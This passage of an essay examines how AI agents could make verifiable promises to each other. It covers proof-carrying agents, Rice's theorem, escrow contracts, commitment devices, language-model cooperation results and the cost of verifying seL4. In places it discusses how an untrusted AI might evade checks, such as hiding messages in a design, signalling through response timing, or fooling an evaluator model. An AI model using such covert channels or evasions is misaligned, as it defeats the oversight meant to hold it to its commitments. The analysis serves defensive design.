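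Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proving, but would not help with modelling and specification until superintelligence arrived. The first half of this prediction was right. In 2025 ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, cancelled a plan to pay for specialised AI development because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the same skills, as it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. It chose cybersecurity as the first application, partly because results come faster there than in physical systems. The second half is still in dispute. Ammann, who now runs the programme, wants AI to help people draft specifications and find mistakes in them. But Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) observes that, as proof scales up, what people have to trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which is where Dickson had located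 the problem.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some sceptics go further and say that computer science has already settled the question. Suppose B owns a program called `checker` that reads any agent's code and always correctly reports whether the agent will send its file. A could then submit this agent:

```
def contrary(request):
    if checker(contrary) == "sends":
        return WITHHOLD
    return SEND
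```

If the checker reports that this agent sends, it withholds. If the checker reports anything else, it sends. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. (The agent can refer to its own code by the same method as CliqueBot.)

The argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. `contrary` runs the checker on its own code. If the checker reports that `contrary` has the property, `contrary` behaves like a program that lacks it, and vice versa. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the general result, now called Rice's theorem, that no program can correctly decide such a property for every program.

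B's checker doesn't have to decide every case, however. It could return "don't know", as long as it never approves an agent that would withhold. In March 2026 gelisam, in *AI Safety via Static Analysis*, published two demonstrations of neural network verifiers that are cautious in this sense, never calling an unsafe network safe. A cautious checker has to return "don't know" for `contrary`, which then sends. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that `contrary` sends, but the checker can never report it. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related result under strict definitions: a system that never makes a false claim, and that people trust never to make one, cannot match human reasoning on every problem.

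Rice's theorem also doesn't stop A from writing a program that is easy to prove things about, such as the factorial function with its three-line proof. Omohundro answers people who cite undecidability by noting that engineers can design their own software for verification, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. A company that wants to trade has no reason to submit `contrary`.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a neural network with a fixed number of layers, because it concerns programs with no limit on their time or memory, and such a network always finishes its calculation. B could in principle run A's network on every message of up to 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such messages. That is too many to test one by one, but a clever enough proof might make this unnecessary. In *The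 Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses incomputability, among other limits, to argue that complete control of AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, whereas B only needs to know about one action.

A better sceptical argument is that designing for proof requires somebody who knows why the program works. Omohundro says that every competent programmer has an argument in mind for why the code is correct, and that writing the argument out formally makes it about four to ten times longer. Training a network produces no such argument. It adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and there may be nobody at A who knows why the agent sends files when it does. Proof-carrying code depends on the producer having that knowledge, and without it, A is hardly better placed than B to find a proof.

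Omohundro answers this too, arguing from Gödel's completeness theorem that any system that is safe has a proof of its safety, which AI could then look for. This claim is too strong, because the theorem guarantees a proof only of what holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and some true facts about programs do not. For example, a FairBot withholds from a program that always withholds, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it does. For a safe network that always finishes, a proof does exist, because one can list every input and its output, but nothing guarantees a proof much shorter than that list.

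### A partner who wants the check to pass

The people who built the well-known verified systems wanted them to work, so they had no wish to exploit any gap in the specification. But a party to a deal may want to pass the check and still break its promise, and it needs only one gap to do so.

Suppose B's specification mishandles one input in a billion. An honest agent that makes a million swaps has about a 0.1% chance of encountering that input, but a dishonest company that knows about the gap can trigger it in the first swap. For example, B could demand a proof that A's agent sends its file if B's file arrives by noon. If the agent reads the time from A's server, A can set the server's clock five minutes fast. When B's file arrives at 11:58, the agent records it as late and withholds its own, and the proof remains valid.

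A version of this argument, applied to bridges, appears in the replies to Dickson. Omohundro proposed writing engineers' design rules in Lean, so that anyone could check a certificate showing that a bridge follows them. Another commenter answered that the rules work because engineers want bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed the rules and still collapsed.

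Omohundro draws the opposite conclusion from the threat of cheating, because only a proof can cover everything that a given class of attackers might do. He also gives an example of an attack outside such a class. In Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which defeats any proof that assumes memory keeps its contents. He proposes modelling the electronics as well. A sceptic can reply that the new model will also rest on assumptions, and that an attacker will look for them.

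Ammann and Dalrymple have a more specific defence for when an untrusted AI produces something that others will use. They would require a proof that the AI's answer, and no other, meets the specification. Dalrymple imagines asking for the design of a face mask and adding a ranked list of some 50 tiebreakers, until only one best design remains. The AI then cannot hide a message or a flaw by choosing among equally good designs, and can choose only whether to answer. A commenter noted that the AI could still send signals through how long it takes to answer. This defence suits an instruction like "send the file with this fingerprint", but not "negotiate a fair price", which has many acceptable answers.

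A valid proof about the agent that actually runs does limit how A can cheat. A could otherwise hide a cheat anywhere in billions of weights, but now has to exploit the theorem statement or the trusted base, both of which B can choose and study. Companies could also reuse one statement across thousands of deals and repair each gap that somebody finds. These repairs help later traders more than the first victim, and a dishonest company will save a good gap for a valuable deal.

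### Four answers at 95%

B needs to be right about behaviour, specification, identity and persistence. If B is right about each 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right about all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A perfect proof of behaviour would raise this only to about 86% (0.95³). If ten swaps all have to succeed, B needs to be right 40 times, which without the proof happens about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

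Whether 81% is enough depends on the stakes. In the original swap, B gets 3 if A sends and 0 if A cheats, so B averages about 2.4, more than the 1 it gets without a deal. If B lost 20 when cheated, the average would be about −1.3, and B should refuse. B would then need an overall reliability above 91% to accept, which requires almost 98% reliability on each question.

The 81% assumes that errors are independent, but dropping that assumption does not lower it much. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, at least one of the four is wrong no more than 20% of the time, so all four are right between 80% and 95% of the time. However, the 95% accuracy of each answer may be an average over very different partners. Suppose that nine partners in ten are honest and that B is always right about them, but that each answer about a dishonest partner is right only half the time. Each answer is still right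 95% of the time overall, and all four are right in about 91% of deals, which is more than 81%. But with a dishonest partner, all four are right only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) if the errors are independent.

Optimists can add a second check to each question. If each check misses 5% of errors and the two are independent, the chance of getting all four answers right rises to at least 99%. But checks that rely on the same chip or the same AI model tend to fail together. Dickson points out that the identity check is especially weak when B reaches A's agent only over the internet. In 2025 Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the 2026 programme document still lists the problem as open.

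Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed-safe AI never required a zero failure rate, only a reliable bound on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that nobody would be much reassured by a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time. The reply is fair for pathogens, but companies accept worse odds in ordinary trade, so his case is weaker for small deals than for catastrophic risks.

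### What would change a sceptic's mind

Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a working demonstration instead of more papers, and in 2024 proposed a bet about a mechanical lock. The sceptic wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both designed a lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and built at least three copies. The optimist wins if such locks exist and experts have tried and failed to pick them by the end of 2027. A lock is a good test of the arguments about models and adversaries because it is a small physical object that people have good reason to attack.

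To answer the argument about weights, somebody would have to prove that a full-sized language model takes a stated action in response to every message in some large and varied class, with a bound tight enough to rely on in a trade. A well-paid team of skilled attackers with good AI tools would then try to build a model that passes the same check but breaks the promise. If they failed for about a year, sceptics would have few objections left. A proof about a short program placed in front of the model would not answer the argument, because sceptics already accept that such programs can be verified.

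## The view that agents should verify something smaller than the whole agent

Supporters of the third view would verify only a short program that carries out the promise and that neither company can alter once the deal starts. They would leave both learned agents unverified and let them negotiate however they like. B then doesn't need to know why A's agent sends files, because A's agent no longer decides whether the file goes out. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of a program that an adversary wrote "hopeless in practice". A program is much easier to verify when both sides agreed on it and its author wrote it with a proof in mind.

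### An escrow for the datasets

People often handle such a swap by giving both goods to an escrow agent, a third person who passes them on once both have arrived. The agent could keep both goods, release one too early, or hold on to them to collect the income. Van der Meyden (2018), in *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts*, replaces this person with a short program that has functions for depositing, exchanging and cancelling. Adapted to files, it might look like this:

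```
class Escrow:
    def __init__(self, hash_a, hash_b, deadline):
        self.expected = {"A": hash_a, "B": hash_b}
        self.deadline = deadline
        self.held = {}
        self.closed = False

    def deposit(self, party, file):
        if self.closed or clock() >= self.deadline:
            return
        if sha256(file) == self.expected[party]:
            self.held[party] = file
        if len(self.held) == 2:
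            release(to_a=self.held["B"], to_b=self.held["A"])
            self.close()

    def timeout(self):
        if clock() >= self.deadline:
            self.close()

    def close(self):
        self.held.clear()
        self.closed = True
```

A working version would also check who is calling, store large files and handle network faults, which might bring it to a few hundred lines.

At eleven o'clock the two agents settle the terms, and each supplies the hash of its file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file by a standard formula, and it should be infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. Both companies check that the escrow has started with these two hashes and a deadline of noon. A uploads its file at 11:20, and the program keeps it because the hash matches. If B uploads the right file at 11:45, the program sends each file to the other company and erases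 its own copies. If B uploads nothing, or a different file, the program erases A's file at noon, and A loses nothing because it still has the original.

The swap now has different payoffs:

| | B deposits | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A deposits** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Depositing is never worse for A than not depositing, and it is better if B deposits too. Neither agent has to predict the other, so they don't need Löb's theorem or nested simulations.

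The exchange still needs a middleman, however. *Fair Exchange in the blockchain* (2023) notes that two parties provably cannot carry out a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Roughly, if they only send each other messages, one of them will get everything it wants first and can then stop. The escrow program is the third party, and somebody has to run it. It could run on a server that provides attestation, or as a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared database that many computers maintain together, and it works as long as most of them (by some measure) are honest. Anyone can read what a smart contract stores on a public blockchain, so A and B could not upload their datasets there unencrypted. *FairSwap*, a protocol for selling files, uses the contract mainly as a judge that completes the exchange if buyer and seller disagree.

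### What the proof has to say

Even for a program this short, the obvious specifications are wrong. Van der Meyden begins with "at the end, each side has the other's asset". No program can guarantee this, because one side may never deposit. The second is "if the program finishes, each side has the other's asset". An escrow with no way to cancel satisfies this, but it could hold Alice's asset forever while she waits for Bob. The third allows either a completed swap or a return to the starting position, but a program that does nothing satisfies it.

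Van der Meyden's solution is to specify what each party can bring about. Alice and Bob together must be able to complete the swap, and Alice must be able to end up with one of the two assets whatever Bob does. She is not guaranteed to get her own asset back, because Bob might complete the swap while her request to cancel is still on its way. For concrete contracts, van der Meyden found that a simpler logic about the order of events was enough, and that a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, could verify the contracts automatically.

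For the datasets, a proof would have to establish that:

- the program never releases one file without the other;
- it releases both if both correct files arrive before the deadline;
- otherwise it erases whatever it holds, and reveals nothing about the contents;
- nobody can change the hashes or the deadline after the start.

The trusted base still includes the hash function, the host and the clock, which neither company should control. It also includes `release`, a single line that sends two files over a network, where one transfer might fail. The companies could exchange encrypted files beforehand and have the escrow publish both keys in one message, but then the program must also check that each key opens the right file. All this is ordinary code, and people have verified much larger programs.

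The proof does not show that the data is valuable. Protocols such as *FileBounty* (2020) assume that the buyer already knows the hash of the file it wants. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) also relies on a known hash, which its contract uses to decide whose deposit to return after a complaint. But B gets the hash of A's file from A, so a matching hash would not rule out a file of random noise. The escrow could reduce this risk by showing B's agent 100 random records before releasing anything. If 5% of the records were fake and B's agent could recognise a fake, it would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). It would find nothing if A had altered the records in a way that B's agent cannot detect.

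The escrow also cannot stop A from reselling B's data, because by then the data is on A's servers and the program has closed. Escrow suits promises to hand over, at one moment, something the program can hold and recognise. Physical goods do not meet that condition. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, argues that nobody can trade them securely on a blockchain without accepting one of the three things in the title.

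### Devices that bind a player

An escrow is a commitment device, game theorists' term for anything a player can choose in advance to fix how it will play. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general theory of devices that respond to each other. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can do so and reach a cooperative settlement.

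The lawyers must respond to each other's type, not to each other's moves. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring every device to give a definite move against every device the other player could choose. They then prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for finite two-player games. The theorem also covers outcomes that depend on a shared lottery, which the players can run themselves. Suppose companies A and B both want an exclusive licence. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2, and A gets the licence if the numbers match. Either company can guarantee a fair chance by choosing its number at random.

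Kalai and colleagues count contracts among these devices, since a contract binds each side only if the other signs the same text. One useful kind transfers money depending on what the players do. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who withholds pays the other 3. If B sends, A now gets 3 by sending and 5 − 3 = 2 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 + 3 = 3 by sending and 1 by withholding, because the two payments cancel. Sending is better for A in both cases, and any payment above 2 has this effect. The contract doesn't have to hold the datasets, but it needs money on deposit and a way to tell whether each file arrived. It therefore suits promises whose breach is easy to observe and whose compensation the players can afford.

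A mediator acts for everyone who delegates to it, following a plan it published in advance. In the swap, the plan could be to send both files if both companies delegate, and to withhold the delegating company's file if only one does. Delegating is never worse for A than acting for itself. The mediator must be able to act for each company, so it suits actions that a company can hand over completely, such as routing a vehicle or placing an order. It is poorly suited to actions that a company could still take without the mediator's knowledge.

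A guard program sits between an agent and its tools and only blocks certain actions, such as payments above $10,000 or messages to unapproved addresses. It resembles the gatekeeper that Ammann and Omohundro propose, but it can apply a fixed rule without requiring a proof from the agent. Kalai and colleagues mention devices that only narrow a player's choices and let the player choose among those that remain, but they leave the theory of these devices to later work.

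Guards suit promises not to do something, when the forbidden action has a recognisable form and must pass through the guard. A guard on A's outgoing traffic could block exact copies of B's dataset, but not a summary of it or a copy that an employee carries out on a disk. Guards are less useful for forcing an action. If a guard made A's agent send its file unconditionally, B could withhold its own and collect 5. A's obligation has to depend on what B does, which requires an escrow or a contract.

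### Building a successor together

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs might do better to merge than to trade. They would jointly build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only during its construction, which Dai thought "much easier than proving or verifying what source code an existing AI is running". This addresses the question of identity, because both parties watch the new AI being built. The two AIs, A and B, can also reduce the risk of transferring assets first. They can design the new AI so that if A transfers its assets and B doesn't, the new AI acts just as A alone would have.

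A successor could keep promises that no escrow can, such as sharing data fairly for ten years in circumstances that neither side foresaw. But it would need judgement, and today that means a trained network. A and B could watch every step of the training and still not know how the network will behave. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* raises the related objection that an AI cannot fully understand a successor as powerful and complex as itself, just as it cannot fully understand such a partner. Building the successor jointly therefore helps most when the successor is simple. The escrow can be seen as a simple successor that both companies have checked and that controls two files for an hour before shutting down.

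Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, posted that September, observes that two agents who are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third rational agent, but willing to merge into one that is not. An "agreed weighted average" may therefore be the wrong specification for the successor's goals. Human control is also a problem, because if only A's managers can switch the successor off, they can use that power to drop the promise, and if nobody can, both companies have given up a safeguard.

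### Showing only what the deal needs

Reading another agent's code can reveal more than its owner wants to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks a strong army is 60% likely. Country 2 would accept an offer of 0.3 only if its army is weak, but would accept 0.7 in either case. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer (0.34 against 0.30), so it offers 0.3, and country 2 goes to war if its army is strong.

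Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn the location of a weak point. If an attack there would lower country 2's payoff by another 0.2, it would end up with 0.5 after an inspection, compared with 0.7 on average from the war, so it refuses. The solution is conditional disclosure, in which country 2 opens its bases only if country 1 has already committed to offering 0.8 if the army is strong and to not attacking the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1.

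Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices that condition both their moves and their disclosures on the other players' devices. Such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player, on average, at least as much as the others could limit it to while keeping their private information secret. Secrecy matters because a player who knows the others' private information is harder to punish.

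A party does not need to attach conditions to disclosure if it can reveal only what the deal requires. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows that if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, a strong country would do so, and a refusal would therefore reveal weakness. Neural networks are closer to the harder case, where proving one thing exposes another. If A's agent has no cleanly separated modules, B might also find the lowest price A would accept when it inspects the weights for a willingness to send.

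Di Giovanni and Clifton also give a program, based on Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, that discloses and cooperates if the others do. A cheat can exploit it slightly, gaining at most about 0.54 by their bound when ε = 0.05 and the top payoff is 5. Sharing the program can reveal the secrets, so they suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies read each other in full, but only their decisions leave the box. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The box would be another small program to verify. The copies would still have to understand each other, and Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could do this unless their developers coordinated. An escrow requires less, because B reads only the escrow's code, which contains none of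 A's secrets.

### How language models use these devices

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these mechanisms among language models. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four games, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. For contracts and mediators, each model in a game proposed a design, the models voted, and they played under the winning design. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulated process in which higher-scoring models became more common.

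| Mechanism | All pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Reputation did badly partly because the models were unsure what a new partner intended, and giving them more history made the results worse. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when the winning plan was sound.

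The models were less reliable at writing contracts than at accepting them. In a trust game, all but one model produced a contract that made cooperation a stable choice only 50 to 67% of the time. Voting hid many of these failures because one good proposal was enough. Contracts could also be lopsided: Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", earned 56%.

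The results support the middle view on one point, that models which defect when left alone will often choose to bind themselves if given a way to do so. They do not test whether the binding would hold, because the experimenters' software enforced every contract perfectly and had access to every move, and no model could send noise in place of a file.

### Promises about judgement

Critics of the middle view object that a small program cannot check the promises that matter most. It can easily check "send the file with this hash", but "negotiate in good faith", "do competent work" and "use our data responsibly" all require judging whether the agent kept its word, and a program that could do this would be about as complex as the agent. The escrow would then secure only the parts of the deal that are easy to check.

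Supporters reply that the program can hold the money and leave the judging to a named party. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for commerce between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an escrow in which a client deposits a budget, a provider submits work, and only a named evaluator can mark the job as completed. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes a contract that uses an arbiter only when there is a dispute, and the party that starts the dispute must bet on winning it.

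A wager can discourage false complaints even if the arbiter makes mistakes. Suppose the arbiter is right 90% of the time and a false complaint that succeeds is worth 5. A false complaint then gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average and loses 0.9 times the wager, so any wager above about 0.56 makes lying unprofitable. An honest complaint over the same amount is still well worth making.

This reply narrows the problem considerably, because A and B only have to agree on an evaluator instead of verifying each other. The evaluator can build up a record over thousands of deals, and it controls only the money in escrow. But if the evaluator is a language model, its weights are as opaque as those of A's agent, and a dishonest provider has good reason to look for work that fools it.

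The reply is weakest for breaches that are hard to detect. Suppose a swap gains each company 2, but A could earn 10 by reselling B's data, and B would catch it one time in five. A bond that A forfeits when caught would have to exceed 50 to deter resale. If B would catch it only one time in a hundred, the bond would have to exceed 1,000, and A would do better to turn down the deal.

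## What hand-written proofs of real software cost to make and maintain

The three views differ first on how much work the proofs take. Mutual proof between whole agents means verifying a lot of code, and verifying it again after every update, whereas an escrow needs a proof about a few hundred lines that rarely change. Until recently people wrote such proofs by hand, and a few projects kept good records of the work. AI provers have since changed how much of it people need to do. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, for example, models did nearly all of a verification job that the company thinks would have taken people 2.5 person-years. But the records of human work still show how the work grows with program size, and how much of it people had to repeat when the program changed.

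### How a team proved a kernel correct

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. It is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved everything they could, including most device drivers, into ordinary programs outside it. About 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code remain. In July 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof in Isabelle that the C code does what its specification says. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The team left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, and took the compiler and the hardware on trust.

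The property is called functional correctness, and it means that the C code never behaves in a way that the specification rules out. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, explain that they described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what program runs next, is a good example:

- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, lets the kernel pick any program that is ready to run.
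- The executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, makes the kernel search its queues of waiting programs from the highest priority down.
- The C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays.

The team then proved that each description refines the more abstract one before it. To link the C code to the executable specification, they defined when a state of the C program matches a state of the specification. They then showed, for every operation, that if the two states match beforehand, any state the C program can reach afterwards matches one the specification can reach. A similar argument links the executable specification to the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

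Linking the two specifications took 8 person-years and 110,000 lines of proof, while linking the C code to the executable specification took 3 person-years and 55,000 lines. About 80% of the effort on the specifications went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. An example might be that every backward link in a list points to the right element. Proving an invariant like this took a lot of work because the team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves it, including operations that don't handle the list. They proved about 80 such invariants.

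Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof turned up another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case the code checked for the wrong value when the hardware signalled that it had no interrupt to report. The earlier proof about the two specifications had exposed deeper mistakes and led to some 500 changes, about half of them corrections to the algorithms or the design. These numbers suggest that B would miss many bugs by trying out A's program for an afternoon, but they don't show how many a long test campaign would have missed, because the kernel had seen only light use by then.

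### What the person-years count

Published figures for the effort spent on seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different things. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the detailed breakdown. The figure of 25 appears in *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It also appears in Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, which attributes about 12 of the 25 person-years to the kernel proof itself.

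| Person-years | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype |
| 11 | The two refinement proofs |
| 20.5 | The refinement proofs (11), the formal specifications (0.5), and general tools and libraries (9) |
| 22.7 | All the proof work (20.5) and the kernel (2.2) |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |
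| 8 | The team's estimate for a second, similar kernel, including its proof |

A journalist had concluded that verification made a kernel 25 times as expensive. Toby Murray (2015), another member of the team, guessed that this came from dividing the older figure of 25 person-years by the one person-year that an untested kernel might take, and he recommended the 2014 breakdown instead. By the team's figures, the refinement proofs took five times as long as writing the kernel, and all the proof work took about nine times as long. Preparing for the proof doesn't seem to have slowed the programmers down, since a comparable kernel called Pistachio took about 6 person-years to write.

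The 2014 paper puts the cost at $362 per line of code for the full 22.7 person-years and $127 for a repeat taking 8 person-years. Klein's earlier paper gives about $700 per line for all 25 person-years, $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel proof, and $230 for a repeat. At 8,700 lines of code, the 2014 figures imply labour costs of about $140,000 per person-year and the earlier ones about $245,000, which explains most of the gap between the papers.

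All these figures are below industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which uses formal models of the design but connects them to the code by testing and inspection. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, partly because a certificate involves more than verification.

The comparison with ordinary software depends on whether one counts the first kernel or a repeat. A standard estimating tool puts a conventional program like seL4 at 4 person-years. The first kernel took nearly six times that estimate, and the team forecast that a repeat would take twice the estimate. This probably explains why the team wrote of "a factor of two" in 2014 and of a factor of five in a later paper. The factor of five is better evidence, since the factor of two relies on the team's forecast of its own productivity.

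Later proofs about the same kernel took much less work. One proved integrity, the property that a program cannot change data without permission. The team proved this about the short abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. This took about seven person-months, which the team estimates is a tenth of the effort of proving it directly about the C code.

Confidentiality took about 41 person-months because refinement does not automatically preserve it. If a specification allows two outcomes, the code can leak a secret through its choice between them and still meet the specification. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification and update the existing proofs before starting the confidentiality proof. For companies that exchange promises, a program with a full correctness proof is a good base for further guarantees, but "we will not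 leak your data" may take several times as much work to prove as "we will not alter it".

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Projects can be compared by their proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of code they cover, but the ratio depends on which proofs are counted. For seL4, dividing the often-quoted 200,000 lines of Isabelle by 8,700 lines of C gives a ratio of about 23. That total includes libraries and tool-generated proofs. The two refinement proofs alone come to 165,000 lines, for a ratio of about 19.

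The table shows this ratio for several systems, with sizes in thousands of lines. Most of the numbers come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) by Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4. The figures for the file system BilbyFS come from his *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Ratio | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
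| seL4, a microkernel | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | The kernel meets its specification even when several processors run it at once |
| BilbyFS, two operations only | 0.5 | not given | 7.5 | 15 | Both operations meet their specifications |
| SeKVM, the core of a system that runs virtual machines | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | Other software cannot read or alter a virtual machine's data |
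| Ironclad, a set of secure server programs | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | The programs meet their specifications and release only the information these permit |

The fourfold difference between the proof-to-code ratios of Ironclad and seL4 doesn't show that Ironclad's team was four times as efficient. Heiser calls the ratio "a meaningless metric", and gives the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] still passes. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added condition strengthens the guarantee but makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so the ratio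 rises.

In a negotiation, A could make its agent look cheap to verify by promising less, so B should judge a proof by its specification before its length or price.

The properties vary even more across the rest of the field, so no single number could rank the projects by efficiency. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* lists several other systems verified by the mid-2010s. CompCert and CakeML are compilers, so their proofs are about whether a translated program behaves like the original. The proof for the file system FSCQ covers what happens to files after a crash, the one for IronFleet covers several machines that work together, and another covers the code that authenticates messages in the cryptographic library OpenSSL.

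The method also affects the ratio. The seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM teams wrote their proofs step by step in a proof assistant. The Ironclad team used Dafny, whose automatic solver finds many of the steps itself, so the team didn't have to write them. Heiser's curves suggest that automatic tools cut the amount of proof by a factor of about five when they work, though he doesn't claim the curves are predictive. He thinks these tools can handle only fairly simple specifications, and in 2025 he saw no prospect of their verifying something as complex as seL4 any time soon.

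The counts can also be wrong. Heiser found the ratios in a paper whose authors he doesn't name, and asked them for the missing data. For one system written in Rust, the paper gave a ratio of 7.5, but the updated figures gave 2.3.

### How the cost grows with size

A 300-line escrow and an agent's 300,000-line software would both need proofs, so the main question is how the effort scales with size. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) reports data on nine projects connected with seL4. Effort in person-weeks had a strong linear relationship with size in lines of proof, both for whole projects and for individuals, so a proof twice as long took about twice as much work.

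The effort per line of proof still varied between projects. The seL4 refinement proofs took 11 person-years for 165,000 lines, or about 15,000 lines per person-year, while Heiser's figures for BilbyFS give about 25,000. But within these projects, length alone didn't make each line harder to write. If large systems take disproportionate effort to verify, it must be because their proofs grow faster than the systems do.

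Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other big developments. They compared the length of each lemma's proof with the size of its statement, measured by the number of different definitions the statement involves. Proof length grew with the square of statement size, so a statement with twice as many definitions had a proof about four times as long.

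Heiser finds this intuitive. Proving that code preserves an invariant requires considering all the data that could affect the invariant and all the other code that could change that data. Both grow with the system, and the number of possible interactions grows with their product.

In seL4, specification size was roughly proportional to code size. Together with the two studies, this suggests that verification effort grows with the square of code size. A program ten times the size of seL4 would then need about 1,100 person-years for its refinement proofs, compared with 110 if effort grew in proportion to code size.

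This extrapolation is rough. Matichuk and colleagues measured single lemmas, not whole systems, and they found a much weaker relationship when they included definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A later study of an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of roughly 200 entries, although the best fits were mostly in software verification. Klein and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone can use these results to predict the cost of a new project.

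A large system also takes less work to verify if its parts are independent. If the work grows with the square of size, each of ten equal parts takes a hundredth of the work of the whole system, and all ten together take a tenth, so the 1,100 person-years would fall to 110. In practice the reduction is smaller, because somebody has to specify how the parts communicate and prove that they work together.

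A microkernel benefits little from this, since its designers have already moved out everything that was easy to separate, and what remains is closely connected. Klein expected ordinary applications to be better targets. The BilbyFS file system partly supports this. Its verification took about 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Part of the reduction came from its modular design and part from Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent source. But the team verified only two of the file system's operations, and smaller pieces of code take less effort per line if total effort grows with the square of size. The file systems written in Cogent also used about twice as much processor time as those hand-written in C.

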